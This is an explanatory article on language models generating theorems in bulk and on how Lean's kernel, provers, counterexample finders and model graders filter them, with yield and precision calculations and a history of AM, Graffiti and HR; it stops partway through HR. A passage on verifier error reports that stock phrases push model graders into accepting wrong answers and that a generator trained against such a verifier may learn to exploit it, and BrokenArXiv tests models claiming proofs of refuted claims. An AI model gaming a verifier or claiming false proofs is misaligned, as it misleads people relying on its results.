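# Mass generation of theorems by large language models, and how automatic verification filters them

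## Theorems, proofs and the programs that check them

In mass theorem generation, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes mathematical statements and proofs in bulk, and other programs filter out the faulty ones. The filtering depends mostly on proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of mathematics written as code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, around 45% of them with some code for the proof assistant Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. No single reader could get through that many papers quickly, so it matters a great deal what a program establishes when it accepts a proof.

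### One small theorem

A statement is a precise mathematical claim, true or false, without its proof. "The sum of two even numbers is even" is a statement, and so is "the sum of two odd numbers is odd", which is false. A conjecture is a statement that someone proposes as true but has not proved. A proof is an argument that derives a statement from definitions and established facts. A theorem is a statement that has a proof.

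The sum of two even numbers is even, and the proof takes two lines. A number is even if it is twice some whole number. If *m* = 2*j* and *n* = 2*k*, where *j* and *k* are whole numbers, then *m* + *n* = 2(*j* + *k*), which is also twice a whole number.

Mathematicians often use "theorem" to mean either a statement alone or a statement together with its proof. The ambiguity is harmless in conversation but matters here, because a computer handles the two very differently.

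### The same theorem in Lean

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, and most current AI work on formal mathematics uses it. Lean's own textbook proves the even-number theorem in a few lines. With slightly different names, they look like this:

```
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ k, a = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
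    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines *a* as even if there exists (∃) a *k* with *a* = 2*k*. The next two lines are the statement. It takes two natural numbers *m* and *n* and the hypotheses `hm` and `hn` that both are even, and the conclusion comes after the colon. Everything after `:=` is the proof. It unpacks the hypotheses to get *j* and *k*, gives *j* + *k* as the number whose double is *m* + *n*, and does the algebra with `rw`, short for "rewrite".

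In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. Checking a proof is therefore type checking, the same operation that an ordinary programming language uses to prevent adding a number to a word. Logicians call this link between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence, and *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) gives the background. A small core program called the kernel performs the final check. Commands such as `rw`, called tactics, only help to write the expression. A bug in a tactic doesn't endanger the result, because the kernel still checks whatever the tactic produces.

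Hardly anyone starts from bare definitions, as the example does. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, supplies definitions and theorems that other proofs can cite. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it has over two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate mathematics. Mathlib has its own `Even`, defined by *n* = *r* + *r* instead of the *a* = 2*k* used above, and somebody has to notice that the two definitions are equivalent.

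Every proof ultimately rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard axioms, one makes equivalent propositions equal, another picks an element from any nonempty type, and the third concerns quotients, which treat related objects as equal. Users can add more axioms, but this is risky because Lean has no way to test whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. Lean's *Axioms* chapter shows that anyone who adds the axiom `False` can prove that 2 = 5.

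The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. If `by sorry` replaces the proof above, the file still compiles, with a warning. People can therefore state a theorem now and prove it later, and a system can check that a statement is well formed before attempting a proof. The placeholder uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove any statement. According to Lean's reference manual, the editor's blue check marks can appear beside a theorem that relies on an unfinished one elsewhere. The command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing every axiom a proof uses, directly or through other theorems.

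When the kernel accepts a proof that uses no axioms beyond the standard three, the formal statement follows from the definitions in the file and its imports. This does not show that the statement is important. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify 17 + 18 = 35.

### Why a model gives many answers to one question

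A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. Two answers to the same prompt therefore usually diverge early, and may then attempt quite different proofs. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks other tokens more often. Anyone with enough computing power can collect hundreds of separate attempts at one problem.

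A language model samples tokens without checking whether the resulting sentence is true. Training makes correct mathematics more probable, and strong models now prove very hard theorems this way, but a false step can be probable too. For example, this argument reads well but is wrong: "Let *m* and *n* be even. Then *m* = 2*k* and *n* = 2*k*, so *m* + *n* = 4*k*, a multiple of 4." It uses *k* for two numbers that may differ, and 2 + 4 = 6 is not a multiple of 4. In a long proof, every line after such a mistake can follow correctly from it, and *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that the error may be invisible on the surface.

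*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that targets this weakness by asking a model to prove a claim that a recent paper has refuted. Any purported proof must therefore be wrong. A model scores 0 points for claiming to have a proof and 3 for pointing out that the claim is false.

### The loop

Putting a generator together with a verifier gives a procedure like this:

1. The system sets a target, usually a formal statement with `sorry` where the proof should go. In some systems the model invents the statement too.
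2. The model writes a candidate.
3. The verifier runs. If it accepts, the system stores the result and moves on.
4. If it rejects, it returns an error, for instance the line that failed and what remained to prove there.
5. The system either shows the model its failed attempt and the error and asks for a revision, or throws the attempt away and samples afresh. Then it returns to step 2, until the budget runs out.

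A rejected candidate uses machine time but no reader's time, which is the main reason the loop scales. The loop's yield is the share of attempts or candidates that end as accepted results.

In step 5, the model can either revise its failed proof or try again from scratch. Revision gives it more information, but Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, found no advantage in revising. They gave two fairly small models four tries each at difficult competition problems in Lean. The general-purpose Qwen3.6-27B solved 45 of 167 problems when the prompt simply asked again for a correct proof, and 40 when the prompt also contained a failed proof and its error message. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialist in Lean proofs, solved 34 of 137 the first way and 12 the second. Part of the trouble was copying. When DeepSeek-Prover was shown its own failed proof without the error message,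 it reproduced that proof in 60.8% of samples. The error message did help Qwen, which solved only 18 problems when shown a failed proof without it, but mostly by flagging syntax from an obsolete version of Lean.

That result covers two models whose weights Li and Li left unchanged, so it doesn't show that revision is never worthwhile. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeated repair was substantially more efficient than independent sampling, and trains models specifically to repair proofs. The method in *From Sorry to QED* (2026) keeps the part of a draft that works, replaces the failing block with `sorry`, and has the model try to fill the gaps. The proof is complete when no gaps remain and Lean reports no error.

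### Kinds of verifier

The kernel is the strictest verifier in common use, but others are also used, and acceptance by one kind can be much stronger evidence of correctness than acceptance by another.

- A proof kernel certifies that a formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. A rejection means much less: this proof failed, and the statement may still be true. Thirty of the problems Li and Li used failed every time because their statements contained notation that the installed Mathlib could no longer parse.
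- An automated theorem prover looks for the proof itself. One important family, SAT solvers, decides whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables can satisfy a list of constraints. These programs have settled open problems, occasionally with gigantic proofs, as Carnegie Mellon's *From Proof to Program* recounts. If the prover outputs its proof, a separate program can check it. If it runs out of time, nobody has learned whether the statement is true.
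- A counterexample finder tries cases. One bad case refutes a general claim for good, as 2 + 4 = 6 did above, while surviving the search proves nothing unless the search covered every case. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39 and then fails at 40, where it equals 41².
- A scoring program measures a construction. Suppose the task is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 14 so that no three are evenly spaced. A few lines of code can confirm that 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14 qualifies and give it a score of 8. This proves that 8 is achievable. It cannot show that 9 is impossible.
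- A second language model can read an ordinary prose proof and grade it. This needs no translation into code, but what comes back is an opinion, and both the grader and the author may miss the same error.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 models grade proofs. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which made 48 test solutions, and had two experts grade each from 0 to 7. The experts agreed with each other better than any model agreed with the human grades. They scored 0.76 on a standard agreement measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but gave exactly the same grade only 58% of the time. Grading prose proofs is hard for people too, and this is a large part of the appeal of a kernel, which returns the same result for the same proof every time.

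### Translating the statement

A kernel checks only code, so the mathematics must first be rewritten in Lean's language. This is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI system does it. Taylor uses the term semi-autoformalization when a person guides the definitions and statements and the model writes the rest. According to Taylor, autoformalizing a research paper was far from trivial in February 2026 but had become much easier by November.

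The formal statement needs care too, because the kernel checks the proof only against that statement, not against what the mathematician meant. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal one, and compiling is no evidence that it does. Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers with *n* ≥ 3. It compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

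Mistakes that make a statement false are fairly safe, since a false statement has no proof and the loop will keep failing. Mistakes that make the statement easier to prove are more worrying. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) works through the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (on the real line, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. The faithful version says that some point *x* exists whose value is at least as large as the value at every *y*. Swapping the order, so that for every *y* there is some *x* whose value is at least as large, makes the theorem trivial, because *x* can be *y* itself. A model will prove this version instantly, the kernel will accept the proof, and the file may still carry the famous theorem's name. The faithful version also has to say that the set is not empty, a condition the English sentence leaves out, so a word-for-word translation would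 be false.

In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* found some drift in meaning in 19% of one autoformalizer's translations of graduate-level analysis. Results from *Beyond Compilation* (2026) suggest that compiler feedback can increase the number of such errors. In its test on 227 statements, a model without tools produced 54 translations that compiled, and 45 of them were faithful. With compiler feedback, 203 compiled and 127 were faithful. Feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but it also raised the number that compiled and were wrong from 9 to 76.

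*Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) adds a rater that compares the Lean code with the original text and sends its criticisms back along with the compiler's errors. For 73.3% of 300 competition problems, at least one of four attempts compiled and passed a check of meaning, compared with 42.0% for a model trained specially for translation. The check of meaning is a judgment, though, and does not provide the guarantee that a kernel's proof check does.

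They also point out a problem with questions that begin "Find" or "Determine". A theorem has to assert something, so the translator must either already know the answer or write that an answer exists. A statement that only says an answer exists can allow a worthless proof. For example, a prover asked for the set of all solutions can answer "the set of all solutions". Models translating in one pass guessed an answer and wrote it into the statement at a rate of 70.9%. Sage reduced this to 2.7%.

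Reading a statement takes far less skill than writing its proof. After about ten hours of classes, Taylor could confidently check that a model had formalized Taylor's own papers correctly. Reading is harder when Mathlib lacks the definitions a statement needs. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was proposed in November 2026 and needed over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. To understand the last line, a reader has to read or trust the definitions in all the others.

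## What theory says about generating many candidates and checking them

Mass generation relies on the fact that a program can check any formal proof in a finite number of steps, while the search for a proof can be arbitrarily long.

### Checking ends, but searching may not

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a formal proof as a finite list of statements. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a version in which every statement *B* on the list must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier entries, some *A* and "*A* implies *B*". A program can check the list in one pass, comparing each line with the axioms and the lines above it, and the program finishes because the list is finite. Lean's proofs are expressions instead of lists, and some take very long to check, so in practice systems set a time limit and reject any proof that exceeds it.

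The crudest method of finding a proof is to write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check each one. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) traces this idea to the 1950s, when it was called the "British Museum algorithm". If a statement has a proof, the method eventually finds it, though nobody can say beforehand when. If the statement has no proof, the program runs forever, so a search that has found nothing so far doesn't show whether a proof exists.

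Cleverer programs are faster, but none can remove the difficulty. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it is provable. Turing argued, roughly, that "program *P* eventually stops" can be written as a formal statement, and that if *P* does stop, the record of its run is a proof. So, as long as the axioms prove no false statements of this kind, a program that decided provability would also decide which programs stop. Suppose some program *D* could decide which programs stop. Then write a new program that runs *D* on the new program's own code and does the opposite of what *D* predicts. It loops forever if *D* outputs "stops", and stops if *D* outputs "runs forever". Either output is wrong, so *D* cannot exist.

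A system that filters bare statements therefore finds a proof, finds a proof of the opposite, or runs out of time and leaves the statement unresolved. Some unresolved statements have proofs that a better model would find. Others, like the continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, have neither a proof nor a refutation from the standard axioms of set theory. Still others have only impractically long proofs. To show that no assignment of true and false satisfies a formula with 100 variables, a program can always try all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, about 10³⁰ of them. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers believe typical formulas of this sort have no proof much shorter than such a search.

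### Many attempts at one statement

Suppose each attempt at a provable statement has probability *p* of giving a proof that the kernel accepts, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts, 63% after 200, and 99.3% after 1,000. A model with this success rate is good enough if checking its attempts is reliable and takes little compute.

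The formula holds for one statement at a time, and it can greatly overestimate success if *p* is an average over many statements. Suppose that *p* is 10% for half of a collection and 0.01% for the other half. The average is about 5%, which gives a 99.4% chance of success after 100 attempts. But the model will actually solve nearly all of the easy half and about 1% of the hard half, or 50.5% overall. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in data on 128 competition problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, but the average over problems fell much more slowly because a few problems with a tiny *p* remained unsolved after very many attempts.

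A failed attempt is some evidence that a statement is hard, which helps in deciding how to divide a limited number of attempts. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compare two policies in *More Bang for the Buck*. One keeps working on a problem until it is solved. The other cycles through the problems, attempting each once per round and dropping the solved ones. They prove that cycling solves more problems on average at any budget, provided the problems differ in difficulty. Under the first policy, a single very hard problem can use up all the attempts.

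When one model attempts the same statement many times, the later attempts can add little. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, now an old model, on 244 competition-style problems in Lean. The model solved 38 problems with 16 attempts each, 42 with 32, and still 42 with 64. When Burton made the attempts start from a fixed list of 15 different opening moves, the totals rose to 55, 58 and 60. Superficial variety was not enough, since at 16 attempts rewording the instruction left the total unchanged and adding meaningless comments cut it to 25. The fixed openings don't help every model, however, and another system, Goedel-Prover, solved about ten fewer theorems with them.

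The software draws each sample independently, so the formula is correct for one model, one prompt and one statement, but nobody knows *p* for that combination. If the model nearly always tries the same approach and that approach cannot work, *p* is close to zero and the attempts mostly repeat one failure. Across many statements, one model's attempts at the same statement tend to succeed or fail together. *UpSkill* (2026) roughly corrects for this by counting *k* attempts as only *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their successes. With *ρ* = 0.05, 1,000 attempts count as about 20, and the 99.3% above drops to 9%. More attempts cannot raise the effective number above 20, so it is better to lower *ρ* by changing the model, the prompt or the approach.

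### What an accepted result costs

Let *g* be the cost of generating a candidate, *c* the cost of checking it, and *y* the yield per candidate. The system goes through 1/*y* candidates on average for each acceptance, so an accepted result costs

(*g* + *c*) / *y*.

For example, if generation costs 10 cents, checking costs 1 cent and the yield is 0.5%, each accepted result costs $22. Free checking would save only $2. A model that costs five times as much to run but has ten times the yield would lower the price to about $10, so a more expensive model can cost less per accepted result on hard problems.

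The yield should count only new results, because generators produce duplicates. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a loop that generates, verifies, stores and retrains. It shows that if the chance of hitting the *n*th easiest result falls like 1/*n*^*α*, with *α* above 1, the total effort needed to find *D* different results grows like *D*^*α*. With *α* = 1.5, finding ten times as many results takes about 32 times the effort.

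### How many accepted candidates are correct

So far the verifier has made no mistakes. Now suppose that a share *p* of the candidates is correct, that the verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability *t* (the true acceptance rate), and that it accepts a wrong one with probability *f* (the false acceptance rate). Out of *N* candidates it accepts *Npt* correct ones and *N*(1 − *p*)*f* wrong ones. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is

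*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 1% of 100,000 candidates are correct, and *t* = 90% and *f* = 5%, the verifier accepts 900 of the 1,000 correct candidates and 4,950 of the 99,000 wrong ones. It rejects 95% of wrong candidates, but these outnumber correct ones 99 to 1, so only about 15% of the 5,850 accepted candidates are correct. A referee who spends an hour on each accepted candidate needs an average of six and a half hours per correct result.

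The table below shows the share of accepted candidates that are correct as *f* shrinks and problems get harder, with *t* held at 90%. The percentages of correct candidates are illustrative, and measured yields vary widely.

| False acceptance rate | 1% of candidates correct | 0.1% correct | 0.01% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 48% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% | 8.3% |
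| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 47% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The share of errors among accepted results depends roughly on the ratio of the false acceptance rate *f* to the share *p* of candidates that are correct. If correct candidates become ten times rarer, the false acceptance rate has to fall tenfold to keep the share of errors the same. Avestimehr and colleagues call the result a contamination trap. A loop finds the easy results first, so correct candidates become rarer, and a verifier that was safe at the start can become unsafe even if its error rate doesn't change. If the loop also retrains the model on the results it accepted, the errors among them influence the next round of candidates.

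Harder problems can lower *t* too. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that language models acting as verifiers accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder, while their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend. One reason was that the models often worked out their own answer for comparison and got it wrong.

More sampling doesn't fix a verifier that accepts wrong answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) explains that if a system samples until the verifier accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is correct approaches the share given by the formula. If a statement has no proof, more sampling makes the verifier more likely to accept a bogus one. Even if *f* is only 0.1%, and the verifier's errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will accept at least one bogus proof in 1,000 attempts to prove a false statement.

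Measured error rates for language models are much higher than that. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on 500 competition problems. If 1% of candidates were correct, only 2.5% of the answers it accepted would be correct. A specialised model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so 23% of the answers it accepted would be correct, about nine times the share for the first model. This comparison may overstate its advantage, because the wrong answers in its test were artificially corrupted. Error rates also depend on what the generator submits. Single symbols or stock reasoning phrases pushed the false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and to 6.0% for OpenAI's stronger o1, both now old models. A generator trained against such a verifier may learn to exploit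 weaknesses like this.

For the same reason, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sets the goal that a verifier of prose proofs should reject as many wrong proofs as possible while keeping the share of valid proofs it rejects below a small tolerance. Accepting a wrong proof is especially harmful in systems that build on their own lemmas, since one false lemma can serve as a premise for many later results.

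A proof kernel avoids this problem almost completely. Its false acceptance rate *f* is close to zero, so the term (1 − *p*)*f* is too, and nearly every accepted proof is correct whatever the value of *p*. If problems get ten times harder, each accepted proof takes ten times as many attempts but is no less trustworthy. This is the best theoretical argument for using formal proof in mass generation.

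### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks only that the formal statement is proved, so the translation into formal language must be checked too. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are correct. If a kernel accepts 900 of those and nothing else, and 10% of the accepted formal statements are not faithful, then 810 of the 900, or 90%, establish what they were supposed to. With the earlier verifier, which also accepts incorrect candidates, the share would be 810 of 5,850, or 14%.

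This calculation is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that mistranslated statements are no easier to prove than faithful ones. Many are much easier, like the version of the maximum theorem in which *x* can be *y* itself. Suppose a system attempts 100,000 informal problems, translates 90% of them faithfully, and proves 1% of the faithful statements and 5% of the unfaithful ones. It then has 900 faithful theorems and 500 unfaithful ones, so 64% of the accepted results are faithful. If the problems are harder and it proves only 0.1% of the faithful statements but still 5% of the unfaithful ones, it has 90 faithful theorems and 500 unfaithful ones, and the faithful share falls to 15%.

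The kernel has made no mistake here, yet the share of bad results among those accepted is the same as with a 5% false acceptance rate. A mistranslation that makes a statement easy to prove has the same effect as a false acceptance, and it contaminates the accepted results most when real successes are rare. A surprising proof of a very hard problem is therefore a good reason to reread the formal statement.

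A second filter can compare the formal statement with the original, but it can make mistakes, because deciding faithfulness in general is even harder than deciding which programs stop. If it passes 95% of faithful statements and 20% of unfaithful ones, about 86 faithful and 100 unfaithful theorems survive in the harder case, which raises the faithful share from 15% to 46%.

### Truth does not select for interest

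Suppose that every accepted theorem is correct and faithful. Most of them could still be worthless. Any useful axiom system has endless trivial consequences: 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 3 = 5, and so on through all the sums, then every theorem joined by "and" to every other. The trivia need not look trivial either. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, used a short script to generate and verify this:

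Γ(½)²/π + (e^(iπ) + 2)(φ² − φ)(−2ζ(0)) = exp(1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …)

Γ and ζ are the gamma and zeta functions, and φ is the golden ratio. The first term and each of the three factors in the second term equal 1, so the statement reduces to 1 + 1 = 2.

In the precision formula, let *p* now be the share of provable candidates that are interesting. A kernel accepts interesting and dull theorems alike, so *t* equals *f* and the formula gives *p*. Checking removes false statements but does not raise the share of interesting theorems among the provable ones. If dull statements are easier to prove, the share of interesting theorems will be lower among accepted results than among provable candidates.

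Li and colleagues also prove that exploration produces some trivia, even with a perfect checker. In their model, the valuable statements are a hidden subset of the provable ones, and the literature gradually reveals some of them. As a toy example, suppose the statements are the whole numbers, all of them provable, and the literature lists 4, 10, 16 and so on. The valuable statements might be only these numbers, or they might be all the even numbers, of which the literature contains a third. The checker accepts every whole number, so it can't help decide between these two possibilities.

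A generator that sticks to the recorded pattern can guarantee finding at most a sixth of the even numbers, because in the worst case half of the pattern appears in the literature first. A generator that also tries other even numbers can find five sixths of all even numbers if they are all valuable, but it will produce trivia forever if only the recorded pattern is valuable. In general, when the literature records a share *α* of what is valuable, the best guaranteed share is *α*/2 for a generator that produces only finitely many trivia and 1 − *α*/2 for one that may produce infinitely many.

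These limits hold for a specially constructed family of cases and for runs that never end. They don't imply that most output must be trivial, since trivial statements can be a vanishing fraction of the output. The model also assumes that a definite set of valuable statements exists. Still, it shows that information about value has to come from outside the checker.

### Measuring interest

One proposal is to score a theorem by the ratio of its proof's length to its statement's length. Fermat's Last Theorem has a one-line statement and an enormous proof, so it scores well. But a routine calculation can also need a long proof, and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines, as Gangloff points out. The ratio is also easy to inflate. One example is the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than *k* symbols. A few symbols can describe a gigantic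 *k*, yet for suitable systems every proof of the statement is at least roughly the square root of *k* in length. Aksenov and colleagues give this example and note that few people would find such theorems individually interesting.

Another proposed measure is compression, or how much definitions shorten a statement. Its proponents argue that human mathematics lies where layers of definitions shorten things enormously, much as writing 1,000,000 is shorter than making a million marks. One statement in Mathlib would take about 10¹⁰⁴ basic symbols with every definition written out. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) recommends that programs exploring mathematics search compressible regions. But some entries that are only abbreviations or special cases also score very highly on this measure. One abbreviation in Mathlib is 7 tokens long and expands to 10⁴⁸ symbols.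 Finding the best compression also takes a lot of computation, because a program would have to search through possible new definitions.

Usefulness is a more natural criterion. Aksenov and colleagues suggest a variant of PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by links, to find theorems on which other valuable theorems depend. A newly generated theorem has no dependents, however, so this measure cannot filter new candidates. Programs can also learn a measure, though what they learn depends on the goal someone sets for them. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) gives an example of a scoring program that uses an object's connections in a graph of known results and favours proved theorems. A language model can also judge the candidates, but its ratings may reflect what is already famous.

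Gangloff tested several of these measures against theorems that people had singled out in Mathlib, namely the main results listed in each file's documentation, theorems on lists such as "100 theorems", and named theorems. Each score is the share of pairs in which the measure ranked a chosen theorem above one that was not chosen, so guessing gives 50%. The proof-to-statement ratio scored 67–69%, and later use scored 58–63%. A language model given only the statement scored 76–81%. A weighted mix of features of the statement, the proof and the results it uses scored 78–83%, and combining the mix with the model scored 81–87%. Adding later use to the mix did not improve it, which helps a filter that must judge theorems before anything has used them.

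Even a measure that ranks 81% of pairs correctly is a weak filter for large numbers of theorems. Among 100,000 theorems of which 100 are interesting, it would place an average of about 19,000 dull theorems above each interesting one. Obvious trivia might be easier to spot than this suggests, since even the unchosen theorems in Mathlib are ones that somebody thought worth writing down. Near-duplicates are harder to spot. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of chosen theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions, and used the features to pick out the original. Without clues from the surrounding file, the features ranked the original first in 33% of groups, against 21% for random choice.

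## Programs that generated theorems without language models

Programs generated mathematical statements in bulk decades before language models existed, and each needed a way to discard most of its output. Their track records are evidence about which filtering methods worked.

### Scores for interest

Douglas Lenat's AM, a doctoral project from 1976, started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and deletion, and about 240 rules of thumb. It used the rules to make new concepts from old ones, work out examples and look for regularities. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes a rule for cases where some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another. The rule made the overlap a new concept. Some numbers have a set of factors that is also a pair (7 has only 1 and 7), and the rule made these numbers a concept, the primes. Another rule restricted addition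 to primes. The sums appeared to cover the even numbers, which gave Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

AM had no prover, so its only filter was a set of scores. It gave each possible task a priority and always did the highest-scoring one next, and it rated the worth of each concept. Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in about an hour. Lenat's own evaluation chapter, *Evaluating AM* (1978), gives more modest figures. Of about 200 new concepts, about 130 were reasonable to explore, including about two dozen significant ones, and the other 60 or 70 were "real losers". One of the losers tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a third. Another composed the operation of composition with itself. The scores separated good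 concepts from bad fairly well, since the losers ended up with far lower ratings than the winners in all but two cases. AM had still spent time on the losers by then, though only about half as many tasks per concept as on the winners.

Two of AM's ideas were new to Lenat. One was the set of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number (1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24 and so on), which Ramanujan had defined in a 1915 paper. The other was a use of Goldbach's conjecture in geometry: any angle up to 180° is within 1° of the sum of two angles whose sizes in degrees are prime, if 0 and 1 count as primes. This follows from the conjecture because every angle is within 1° of an even number of degrees.

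It is unclear how much of this the program found and how much Lenat put there. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticised AM because its techniques were "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". In the 1990 reprint of their paper, they also complained that a researcher's written theory sometimes fails to match the program in detail. Lenat conceded some sloppiness and explained that the 243 rules listed in the thesis corresponded to about 150 in the program, some of them very big.

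AM's step from sets to numbers is the best test of the criticism. Haase, who rebuilt part of AM, traced this step to a single rule. Given the relations "same size" and "equal" on lists, the rule produced a standard list for each size, so that every list of three things became a list of three T's. AM used the rule only once. The rule could recognise only a few simple relations between lists, and it could do nothing with the concepts it produced. Lenat then supplied the name "Numbers". On this evidence, AM's most impressive step owed a lot to a rule that fitted only that step.

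In *EURISKO*, a paper on AM's successor, Lenat attributed AM's "ultimate failure" to its inability to discover new rules of thumb. Ritchie wrote in *Learning from AM* (1991) that very little later work built on AM.

### Sharper than everything kept so far

Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from the 1980s, covered a much narrower subject, graph theory. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. The user supplied quantities that can be computed for any graph, and the program proposed inequalities between sums of them. It tested each inequality on a database of known graphs and discarded any that failed.

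Early versions of Fajtlowicz's program produced far too many inequalities that passed that test. This became known as the "Sorcerer's Apprentice Problem", according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (2024). Fajtlowicz solved it with a rule called the Dalmatian heuristic, which *The Optimist* (2024) describes as two tests. The inequality must hold for every graph in the database, and for at least one of those graphs it must give a stronger bound than every earlier conjecture.

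In a small made-up example, a program looks for upper bounds on the independence number of a graph, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Its database holds a triangle, a star (one centre joined to three other vertices) and a pentagon. Let *n* be the number of vertices, *d* the smallest number of edges at any vertex, *D* the largest, and *M* the size of the largest set of edges with no vertex in common between any two. The program tries four upper bounds in order.

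| Upper bound | Triangle | Star | Pentagon | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (true value) | 1 | 3 | 2 | |
| *n* − 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | keep, as the first |
| *n* − *d* | 1 | 3 | 3 | keep, sharper for triangle and pentagon |
| *n* − *M* | 2 | 3 | 3 | drop, never sharper |
| *D* | 2 | 3 | 2 | keep, sharper for pentagon |

The rule wrongly dropped the third bound and kept the fourth. The third is a theorem, because each of the *M* edges has at least one end outside the independent set, and these ends are all different. The fourth is false, and adding a path of five vertices to the database corrects both mistakes. The first, third and fifth vertices of the path form an independent set, so the true value is 3. The fourth bound, *D*, gives 2, which is too small. The third, *n* − *M*, gives exactly 3, while the first two give 4. The filter's accuracy therefore depends on the graphs in the database,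 and adding a counterexample can help more than adding a conjecture.

The rule limits how many conjectures the program keeps. When the bounds are whole numbers, each newly kept conjecture must lower the best bound for some graph by at least 1. After the first row, the best bounds exceed the true values by 1, 0 and 2, so the program can keep at most three more conjectures before somebody adds a graph. In the example, two conjectures are enough to lower all the best bounds to the true values.

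Graffiti had a second rule, which dropped conjectures that seemed to follow from earlier ones, and Fajtlowicz posted the rest to a mailing list of graph theorists. *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, reports over 60 papers about them. This is a very good record for machine-made conjectures, but people chose the quantities and did all the proving.

TxGraffiti, a recent program inspired by Graffiti but developed independently, generates inequalities differently. It uses linear optimization, a standard method for finding the best numbers subject to linear constraints, to find the coefficients that make an inequality as tight as possible while still holding for every known graph. Candidates that are false on known graphs therefore never arise. The remaining problem is again to choose among the candidates that look true, and TxGraffiti uses two filters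 to prune them.

### A prover and a counterexample finder

HR, a program by Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh, added automatic checking around 2000. It sent its conjectures to Otter, an automated theorem prover, and sent the ones Otter could not prove to the counterexample finder MACE.

HR stored each concept as a table of examples. In group theory, for instance, it started from the table of all triples with *a* \* *b* = *c*, where \* is the group's multiplication, and built new tables using eight fixed operations. Three of these, applied in order, produce the concept of a commutative group. The first keeps the triples for which *b* \* *a* = *c* is also true, the second drops *c*, and the third keeps the groups in which every pair (*a*, *b*) remains.

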